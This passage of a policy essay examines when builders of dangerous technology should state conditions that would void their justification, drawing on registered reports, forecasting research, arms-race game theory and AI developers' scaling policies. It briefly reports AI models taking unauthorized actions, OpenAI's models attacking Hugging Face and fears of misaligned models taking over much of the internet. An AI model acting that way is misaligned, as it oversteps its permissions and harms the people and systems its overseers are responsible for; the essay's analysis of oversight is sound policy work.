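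The same reasoning applies to a government that reviews its own justifications. Suppose a ministry reviews 100 foreign threats and concludes that 96 persist. If half of the 100 have lapsed, at most 50 of those 96 conclusions can be right. Outsiders who can't see the evidence could still ask how often the ministry's reviewers have recommended stopping anything.

The whole gap between 96% and 44% can't be attributed to advance commitment. In Scheel's earlier count, 42 of 68 registered reports repeated previous research, while none of the ordinary papers did. People may choose to repeat a study because they doubt it. Registered reports of original research supported their hypothesis 54% of the time, compared with 36% for replications. Replication therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, though there were just 26 original reports. Researchers also choose whether to write a registered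 report, and those who do may be more careful or more sceptical to begin with.

In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) made a closer comparison by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again had fewer supported hypotheses. She also checked a smaller sample of 12 papers of each type for signs that researchers had invented a hypothesis after seeing the results and presented it as their original one. She found some in the ordinary papers and none in the registered reports, but thought further research was needed to establish what caused the differences.

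A registered report combines a commitment made in advance, outside criticism of the plan and a guarantee of publication. Preregistration without the guarantee looks much weaker. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 that weren't preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which should help them detect real effects, but allowing for sample size didn't reveal a difference. The 69% and 68% cover all the hypotheses in a study, not only the first, so they aren't directly comparable with the 44% and 96%.

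The plan may matter less than what happens to people who report an unwelcome result. With a registered report, a psychologist whose hypothesis fails still gets a publication, but an engineer who reports that the rival has given up may lose their job, as may everyone else in the laboratory. A government could reduce that penalty by guaranteeing other work for the staff and a budget for the laboratory for some years if the reviewers find that the threat has ended. The idea that this would work in a weapons laboratory is a guess based on psychology journals, but the guarantees would cost little compared with a weapons programme.

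### Forecasters and their own earlier words

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how well political experts forecast events and what they did when they were wrong. According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, he used Bayes' rule to calculate how much the experts should have changed their minds.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure that hard-liners control a rival government. She says the government has a 30% chance of accepting inspections this year if hard-liners control it, and a 90% chance if they don't. If it accepts, she should lower her confidence in hard-line control to about 57%. She has in effect bet her reputation, and her own estimates determine the size of the loss.

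She needs both figures, but few of Tetlock's experts thought of the second without prompting. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they nearly always worked out the odds by assuming their own view of the world was correct. An expert who has only the 30% figure can reply that she never ruled inspections out, and stay at 80%. A builder should therefore record how likely each piece of evidence would be if the threat were real and how likely if it weren't.

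Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. The hedgehogs were more likely to hold on to their views when events contradicted them. They were also more decisive and flamboyant, and the media tended to seek them out. If governments prefer hedgehogs too, the adviser who persuades one that a rival is dangerous may be the kind of expert least likely to notice when the danger has passed.

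Collins writes that many of the experts also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Tetlock could tell because he had the original figures. An expert who thinks she was nearly right has no reason to revise anything, so a written record is useful even if it doesn't bind anyone. Similarly, a builder that doesn't have to write down what would void its justification, but only say so when asked, may give a different answer each year and sincerely believe that its answer has never changed.

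### Larger stakes, whole organisations and unclear results

Most of the experiments on quitting involve individuals, small sums and results that arrive on schedule. A state with a weapons programme, or a company that has raised billions to develop a technology, may wait ten years for evidence and then face disagreement about what it means. Boulding's experiments with executives and Dunegan's test in a working organisation come closer to these conditions, but executives in an experiment don't lose their jobs by dropping a product.

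Higher stakes probably tend to weaken a self-imposed limit, because the builder has more to lose by stopping. The people who wrote the limit may have left, and their successors may regard it as somebody else's promise. If ambiguous evidence encourages people to persist, as it did in the software study, a limit that depends on what a secret foreign programme is doing is particularly likely to fail, because evidence about such a programme is likely to be ambiguous.

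Other people can also challenge an organisation when it breaks or changes a limit, whereas a lone subject who breaks a private rule in an experiment answers only to herself. An employee can read the old limit aloud at a meeting, and an auditor can ask why it has changed. Whether this happens depends on who has seen the text and whether they can object safely. OpenAI's former restrictions on criticism by departing staff would have discouraged such objections.

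The heart trials are the most encouraging evidence that limits set in advance can hold when the stakes are high. The trials were expensive, researchers had built careers on the treatments, and drug companies had an interest in most of the later trials, yet 23 of the 25 reported no benefit on the outcome they had named in advance. But the researchers had entered their outcomes in a registry run by others, and their main funder could survive the failure of any one drug. A state that pays for a secret weapon, builds it and reviews the evidence for it has no comparable outsiders involved unless it appoints them.

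The results with executives weaken the idea that a builder can correct its own bias by writing down a limit. A record still helps, because people forget what they said, but the results suggest that a builder who both sets the limit and decides when it has been reached will probably go on too long. The duty to state is therefore worth much more if it includes giving the statement to someone who can act on it.

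## What a rival learns from published conditions

If a builder publishes the conditions that would void its justification, everyone can check its conduct against them, but a rival can read them too. The rival might learn what to hide, what to fake and how the builder gathers intelligence. The builder can instead give the conditions privately to someone with the power to stop the work.

In late 1995, American intelligence agencies detected preparations for a nuclear test at Pokharan, and American diplomats protested. Many observers think the protest persuaded India to call off the test. According to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), it may also have shown Indian officials what the agencies could detect. Before its tests in May 1998, India took great care to avoid preparations that satellites would easily detect, and the tests surprised Washington.

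If those observers are right, the protest also delayed the tests by more than two years, which may have been worth the loss. A builder that publishes a condition usually reveals less than a diplomat who complains about activity at a particular site, but it can still reveal a lot.

### How a rival could exploit a condition

The imaginary state laboratory will stop if its rival's chance of success falls to 0.2, judged from satellite photographs, purchases of ore and the movements of engineers. If the laboratory publishes these details, the rival can start by hiding the listed signs. It can buy ore through a foreign trading company, put its engineers on a university payroll and build underground. Then it can fake evidence of failure, for example by cancelling a supplier's contract and secretly signing another. The reviewers lower their estimate and the laboratory stops work. The rival also learns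 from the statement that the laboratory will keep its staff and designs for only a year, so it knows how long the deception must last.

In the earlier calculation, a sign of trouble such as a cancelled contract was 30% likely if the rival was going to succeed and 60% likely if it was going to fail. Suppose a rival that is going to succeed fakes the sign half the time when it wouldn't otherwise appear. The sign then appears 65% of the time with a successful rival, so it should no longer reassure anyone. Reviewers who kept using the old figures would think three such signs had lowered the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.11, when the signs should have raised it to 0.56.

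Publishing the conditions probably helps a rival more with faking than with hiding, because a competent rival already expects satellites and hides what it can. A rival would not stage a sham cancellation unless it had some idea that a foreign government would act on it. A published threshold also shows the rival the smallest concession that would be enough, which NATO had reason to keep secret in 1979.

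Publishing a secret project's conditions reveals that the project exists. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that even tightening oversight of secret AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons were coming.

A rival may also want to hide that it has no weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, recount that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. In their model, a small country that must reveal whether it is armed has more reason to arm, since a stronger country may attack if inspectors find nothing. A builder that publishes "we will stop if inspectors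 find no weapons" could therefore make a weak rival more likely to acquire weapons, unless the rival trusts the builder not to take advantage of the result.

### Two games

Some rivals build only because they fear the builder, and might stop if they believed the builder would stop too. Whether a statement can help depends on what each side would gain by building alone. The table gives the builder's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

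| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Builder restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Builder builds, first game | 3 | 2 |
| Builder builds, second game | 5 | 2 |

Let q be the chance that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4q on average. In the first game, building is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so restraint is better whenever q is more than 2/3. A builder who puts q at 0.5 expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from building, so builds. If the rival publishes a condition for stopping and the builder believes it enough to raise q to 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and building 2.8, so restraint becomes the better choice. The builder's own statement can affect the rival in the same way.

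In the second game, building is worth 2 + 3q and restraining is worth 4q, so building is better whatever q is. Even a builder certain that the rival will restrain gets 5 by building and 4 by restraining. A statement therefore changes nothing, and both sides end up with 2 each, although they would prefer 4 each. Game theorists call the first game a stag hunt or trust dilemma, and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

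Even in the first game, a promise of restraint isn't obviously believable. A side that has decided to build gets 3 instead of 2 if the other restrains, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) reports this objection from the game theorist Robert Aumann and answers it with a model in which neither government knows how keen the other is to arm.

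Their model can produce an arms race that almost nobody wants if governments can't communicate. Suppose 10% of governments would always build. The chance that the other side holds back is then at most 90%, so governments that need more than a 90% chance will build too. If those are another 15%, the chance falls to 75%, and governments that need more than that also build. If those are another 10%, the chance falls to 65%. A government in the first game needs 2/3, so it builds as well.

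Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided that governments that always arm are rare enough. Both those governments and the peaceful ones send a conciliatory message. Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to match whatever the other side does, do better by sending an aggressive message, because they then know what to expect. Once they have identified themselves, most of the remaining governments are peaceful and can trust each other. The model also allows an outcome in which everyone ignores the messages, so talk may fail even under these conditions.

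Governments have sent conciliatory messages with mixed results. Baliga and Sjöström describe Churchill's proposal of a naval holiday for 1913 as sincere, but Germany took an aggressive stance and the battleship race continued. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's, without intending to keep the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström think the 1963 test ban treaty may have been sincere on both sides.

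### Which game the parties are in

The parties are in the first game if each prefers mutual restraint to building alone, and in the second if each prefers building alone. The first is more likely when the technology is dangerous to its owner, and the second when the winner would gain a large, lasting advantage.

Researchers disagree about which game describes a race to superintelligence. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people who favour racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, but they may overestimate the gains and neglect how racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race is a trust dilemma. A superintelligence powerful enough to defeat every other military would be worth racing for, but it would also make war more likely and a loss of control more disastrous.

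In one of their examples, the United States thinks that its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds the superintelligence. Ignoring other gains, a Chinese statement that lowered the 20% estimate to 5% would lead the United States not to build.

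*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause whether or not they trust each other. If they fear it less than the rival's victory, both race. In some cases in between, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. In others, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Publishing conditions is most useful in the cases that depend on trust. If the laggard is determined to race, a leader that publishes its conditions may only help it catch up.

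Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on how they perceive the costs, and one state can't observe another's perceptions. A builder in the first game may face a rival in the second, or may wrongly think it does. Suppose the builder thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival will always build. If its statement reassures every other kind of rival, q rises to 0.75 and restraint is the better choice. If it thinks the chance is 40%, q can't exceed 0.6, and it should build however well it words the statement. So a builder with these payoffs can rely on a statement alone only if it thinks the chance of facing a rival that always builds is less than one in three.

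### Whether the rival would believe it

A party can change the game by attaching a penalty to breaking its word. If each side would lose 2 by building while the other restrains, the payoff for building alone in the second game falls from 5 to 3, which makes that game the same as the first.

Patell and Guest call such a penalty tying hands, and their main example is a public promise that voters and other countries would punish a government for breaking. They contrast it with sunk costs, which a government incurs immediately, whatever it does later. Sunk costs are a poor sign of restraint because an aggressive government would willingly incur them too, since it gains even more than a restrained one by deterring attacks while it builds up its power.

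A third option is a deposit that the government loses if it breaks its promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked an adversary. But it would be hard to set the deposit high enough, and a sufficiently powerful government might take the chips back by force.

All these methods have two problems. A penalty that deters a government today may seem trivial once it has overwhelming power, and the officials who made the promise may change their minds or be replaced. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be difficult if the United States were certain to gain such power alone. It becomes more feasible if adversaries are unsure whether the United States could do so or would want to abuse that power, because they then need less reassurance.

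Patell and Guest are discussing a promise not to misuse a technology after acquiring it. A promise to stop building the technology is easier to believe in one respect, because the builder has to keep it while other countries can still punish a breach. But they can punish only a breach they detect, so a rival would need to know that the builder had no hidden project. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret AI systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

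### Publishing less than everything

A builder can publish the kind of evidence that would make it stop without revealing the source. The condition "the rival has stopped enriching uranium" reveals much less than a list of buildings and the heat that satellites would be expected to detect from them. For disputes about whether monitoring works, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) similarly suggests letting a trusted panel keep its methods secret while releasing its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

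The rival may still learn from published verdicts which activity the reviewers were watching, by hiding one activity at a time and waiting for the next six-monthly review. The builder could give its evidence to an international body that publishes only a verdict, though repeated verdicts would carry the same risk. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that properly equipped international organisations can act on intelligence that states wouldn't otherwise share for fear of exposing their sources.

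A better defence is to choose conditions that a rival can fake only by giving up some of its ability to build. A rival bent on winning would willingly spend money on a deception, just as an aggressive government would accept sunk costs. But a rival that dismantles its only enrichment plant in front of inspectors to look harmless has become less dangerous, whatever it intended.

Such conditions are easier to find for some technologies than for others. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large and fixed in place, with a fermenter that could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large AI training runs need conspicuous amounts of chips and power, but he warns that computing power won't always be a good guide to what a model can do.

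Inspections also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. The parties still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recounts that early in 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspections to verify.

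The builder's last option is to give a sealed text to legislators. The rival learns nothing from it, and the builder can't quietly rewrite it. But American rules on covert action show how a government can withhold information from legislators. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only a small group known as the Gang of Eight, and he can renew that restriction after 180 days. Patell and Guest think exceptions like these could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. Legislators who hold a sealed text therefore need the right to see the evidence on fixed dates and the power to stop the work.

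A sealed text can't reassure a frightened rival, because the rival can't read it. The builder could tell the rival its conditions privately, but it would lose little by breaking a private promise. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) compares private channels with public diplomacy and concludes that the better choice depends on how the public reacts to rare signs of reconciliation.

### The version that survives

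The disclosure objection doesn't apply to the middle version of the duty, which requires the builder to record its conditions before the evidence arrives. The weak version also holds, though a builder with a secret project may only have to answer questions from people with clearance.

The strong version holds in part. The objection applies mostly to evidence about whether the rival is still trying, and to some extent to evidence about its intentions, since a rival can fake an interest in a treaty. It hardly applies to evidence about the builder's own accidents or to a finding that the weapon wouldn't protect anyone, so a builder should normally publish those conditions in full. It should also publish its reason for building, the general kind of evidence about the rival that would make it stop, and who will judge that evidence. It can put the exact signs, and if necessary the threshold, in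 the sealed text.

But a rival may guess or steal the sealed part. If the rival could then easily fake everything on the list, the reviewers should ask for better conditions before they agree to keep the list secret.

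## What AI developers have said would make them stop

AI companies have published many conditions for slowing down or stopping, but most concern how dangerous the company's own models become. A company that builds AI because a rival might build it first also needs a condition about the rival. OpenAI published a condition of this kind in 2018, and Anthropic published a set in 2026.

### Conditions about a model's danger

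AI developers usually make if-then commitments. If a model becomes able to do something dangerous, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic built the first version of its safety policy on this principle in September 2023, according to the explanation it published when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic defined the nearer levels of safeguards in detail but left the later ones mostly undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

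Like safety cases, if-then commitments mostly concern the danger of a developer's own work. A company that had every safeguard its policy required could keep building even if all its competitors closed.

Companies have paused work because of danger. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, so the company had said what evidence would end the reassignment. Because the criteria were about security, news about a competitor would not have affected them. Axios also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

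### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

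This defeater undercuts the premise that the rival's success would be far worse than its failure. If the rival is careful and has good aims, there is little reason to race it. The Charter also suggests a probability and a time frame for when the condition would be met, which few later statements do. The consequence is drastic, since OpenAI would have to put its own staff to work on someone else's project.

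But the Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and have presented it ever since as the more careful company. OpenAI could still say that Anthropic isn't careful enough or has the wrong values, and no outsider could overrule it. OpenAI could also say that it is ahead. Its promise to stop competing covers only a project that might build AGI before OpenAI does, so if OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance of success within two years and itself 65%, it could go on competing.

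The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 don't include the promise. That omission doesn't necessarily withdraw it, and the Charter has no rule for amending or ending its commitments. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2019 partly because of that promise is entitled to be told clearly whether it still holds.

### How rivals came into Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned rivals only in an exception for emergencies. The company could loosen its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help prevent it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as it could.

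The 2024 version widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. It could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks had really changed and saying so publicly.

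Under both clauses, a bad rival is a reason for the company to do less about safety, but neither clause requires the company to do more, or stop, if the rival turns out to be weak.

In February 2026, Anthropic made competition the basis of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, from that July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

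Anthropic gave three further reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, since the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

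Anthropic said it could have solved its problem by defining the missing safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. It preferred to rewrite the policy openly before reaching the higher levels, which is better than redefining a safeguard after failing to build it. Still, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it withdrew that promise as its models approached the point where keeping it would be expensive.

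### The promise to delay when in the lead

An appendix to the new policy sets out three scenarios involving competitors. Two can require Anthropic to delay, and both depend on models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning they cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the third, a competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it, but wouldn't necessarily delay anything.

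The table compares the two scenarios that can cause a delay with OpenAI's promise, using the seven parts of a usable statement.

| Part | OpenAI's Charter | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors have strong safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to observe | How close a safety-conscious rival is to AGI | Whether Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and whether any competitor soon will | Whether all competitors with such models, or close to them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
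| Threshold | Suggested: a better-than-even chance within two years | "Clear evidence" | "Strong evidence" |
| Judge | None named | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Timing | None | No fixed dates | No fixed dates |
| Missing evidence | No rule | Anthropic's best judgement | Anthropic's best judgement |
| Consequence | Stop competing and start assisting | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
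| Amendment | No rule | The board approves changes and Anthropic publishes them | The same |

Anthropic says it does not hold itself to the industry-wide standard because less careful companies would overtake it. Its "in the lead" scenario describes in advance when that reason would fail, which is when no rival is close enough to overtake it. Anthropic has promised in writing, as few builders of anything hazardous have, that it would then meet a similar standard and delay development and deployment for as long as it needs to.

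The threshold favours continuing, though, because Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the earlier worked example, the builder's justification lapsed once the rival's chance of success fell to 20%. If "clear" means 95% sure, a company in that position could keep building while the chance was between 5% and 20% without breaking its commitment, even though its justification had lapsed. To avoid this, Anthropic would have to promise to delay unless it had good evidence that a competitor was close.

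The delay also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is six months ahead, regards anything under two months as insignificant, and needs nine months to show that its model is safe. If its competitors keep working at the same pace, it can wait four months, after which the promise lapses and it may continue without having shown this. So Anthropic has promised to give up, at most, the part of its lead beyond the two-month threshold. That follows from its argument about competitors, but it means the promise protects the public less the longer it takes to show that a model is safe.

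Anthropic admits that these commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited", and that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Its rules for going ahead are better. If it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because competitors would impose the risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards and how this affected its decision. If that argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval not only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, but also from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

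This requires Anthropic to state its reason and lets people with less to gain examine it. A small addition would also require the company to publish, each time, what evidence about competitors would have changed its decision.

### Whether the condition has been met

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. The second condition means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If efficiency and computing power together improved ninefold in a normal year, they would improve roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate.

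On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. That arguably satisfies the first half of the "in the lead" scenario, which covers a highly capable model that Anthropic has or will imminently have.

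The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model, he wrote that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A competitor a few months behind is too close for Anthropic to have the required lead if "soon" means within a year, though Anthropic might have it if "soon" means within a month. The policy doesn't define the word, and Anthropic's duty to delay could depend on the definition.

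Amodei announced a delay, from November to January, for a different reason. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and security before training its next generation of models. No incident had prompted the delay. He said it would give Anthropic time to improve both, and especially to protect the model's weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if its progress by January isn't good enough.

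Some headlines described this as a pause on releases, which is a separate measure. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also lists paused launches among the company's voluntary steps. A company can hold back a finished model and still use it and train the next one, so a release pause does less to slow a race than a training pause of the same length. Both measures are responses to danger and do not depend on what a rival does.

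A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether anyone could tell if the training delay was real. Anthropic might have finished one round of initial training and be using its computers for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a sham, since Amodei had made the promise so publicly. Anthropic's policy helps by barring the company from using non-disparagement agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. But if the promise never required much, an employee would find that harder to expose than a broken promise.

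### The incentive not to find a condition met

A company that must stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it, and the tests are often ambiguous enough to let it avoid doing so. Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force. It also admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For this reason, it had promised with an earlier model to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic replaced the policy containing the threshold two weeks after the 10 February assessment.

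A company can have a financial reason to deny that a threshold has been met. Suppose declaring it met would cost the company $10 billion in delayed sales, while being caught by outsiders in a wrongful denial would cost $30 billion. If the company expects a 20% chance of being caught, denial costs $6 billion on average, so it saves money by keeping quiet. If independent evaluators inside the company would catch it half the time, denial costs $15 billion on average and declaring is cheaper. Even if nobody lies, the same incentive affects how many tests managers ask for and which doubtful results they believe.

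Anthropic's record is better than this model would predict. It applied its third level of safeguards in May 2025, and says it has taken a precautionary approach whenever it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. In November it declared, based on a forecast, that the research threshold had been met, when it could perhaps have waited for proof. But the declaration restricts Anthropic less than it once would have. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it has a list of security and monitoring projects to complete, and outsiders must review any Risk Report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

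Companies face a trade-off when they decide what must happen once a stopping condition is met. A severe consequence gives the company a strong motive to deny that it has met the condition, while admitting it changes little if the consequence is mild. Having someone outside the company judge whether the condition has been met would weaken that motive without weakening the consequence. A commitment could also apply retroactively. If later tests showed that a model had already passed the threshold when the company cleared it, the company would have to withdraw the model and pause for as long as it should have paused originally, so it would gain less by failing to look for evidence that the model had passed the threshold.

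Anthropic can also move the threshold. It published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and revised the research threshold in two of the four updates. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, if progress from human effort and new computers had halved while AI doubled what remained, the company would still be below the threshold.

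Anthropic's reason is sensible, since it wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and steady progress may not lead to one. It also published the change and admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. But the board approves such changes after consulting the trustees, and no outsider has to agree. The policy also doesn't prevent the company from applying a new definition to evidence it already has.

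After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic strengthened the policy with an April update stating that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, including ones the policy doesn't list. Managers therefore can't treat the three scenarios as the only permissible reasons to stop.

### What "we would stop" refers to

Amodei had written earlier that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slowing it because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned group of models could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Both reasons concern the danger of the work rather than the strength of a rival.

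Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, democratic governments and companies would coordinate on limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Such evaluators could check whether a company keeps its promises about its own models. They would be less useful for checking a condition about competitors, because they wouldn't necessarily have access to the other companies and would have none to a foreign state's programme.

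The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), comes closest to an advance statement. Amodei called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed people could build it safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The words in brackets belong to the third reason. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, but he attached no such promise to the reason about authoritarian states. If every authoritarian government gave up advanced AI, Anthropic would still have the benefits as a reason to build. His justification is therefore only partly conditional on a rival. It would help to know which part, and Anthropic could clarify this by saying, for instance, how fast it would develop its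 models if no such government were trying to build advanced AI. If it would develop them just as fast, the argument doesn't depend on a rival.

Even as a condition about danger, the promise is hard to apply, because it could remain possible to build AI safely even if it became unlikely that anyone would. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, reports that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at around 15 to 25%. Someone with that estimate can believe that safe AI is possible, and so can someone whose estimate is 60%. To make the promise usable, Amodei would have to give a figure or describe the evidence that would change his mind, such as a series of alignment methods that worked on small models and failed on large ones.

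Amodei also gives a justification that doesn't depend on a rival building powerful AI first, which he calls the Race to the Top. By building carefully and succeeding commercially, Anthropic would push other companies to copy its safety practices, making the overall risk lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. As evidence, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few messages, he writes, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that the strategy works better if Anthropic is ahead, but that being ahead also accelerates everyone.

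This justification could be tested, since it depends on other companies' safeguards improving enough to outweigh the harm from the extra speed. A company that relied on it could say what would count as failure, such as two years in which no competitor adopted any of the company's new safeguards.

RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's position by supposing that things have about an 80% chance of going well if the most careful company develops AI quickly, and only 60% if anyone else does. On those rough numbers, stopping alone would be a bad bet. But the comparison assumes that the careful company's presence doesn't change the 60% figure. If the company has an even chance of developing AI first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, against 60% if it leaves. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points whoever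 wins, staying gives 60% too and has no advantage. Anthropic should therefore state that having such an effect on its competitors would void its justification.

### Critics of Amodei's essays

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes both halves of Amodei's position. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

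Lifland's proposal is also a conditional justification, but where Amodei's approach lets the builder continue until it learns that safety is impossible, Lifland's default is to stop until the builder learns that the rival can't be persuaded. The phrase "seems determined to race" needs defining as much as anything in Anthropic's policy, since a government that wanted to resume could find signs of determination in almost any refusal. But a builder following the rule would at least have to try for an agreement before citing the rival as a reason to build.

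Amodei replies in part that such proposals underestimate how far a delay sets a company back. He called the six-week delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival's progress continued unchanged, six weeks would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. Lifland thinks the delay set Anthropic back much less because its other research continued. His group used a model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low.

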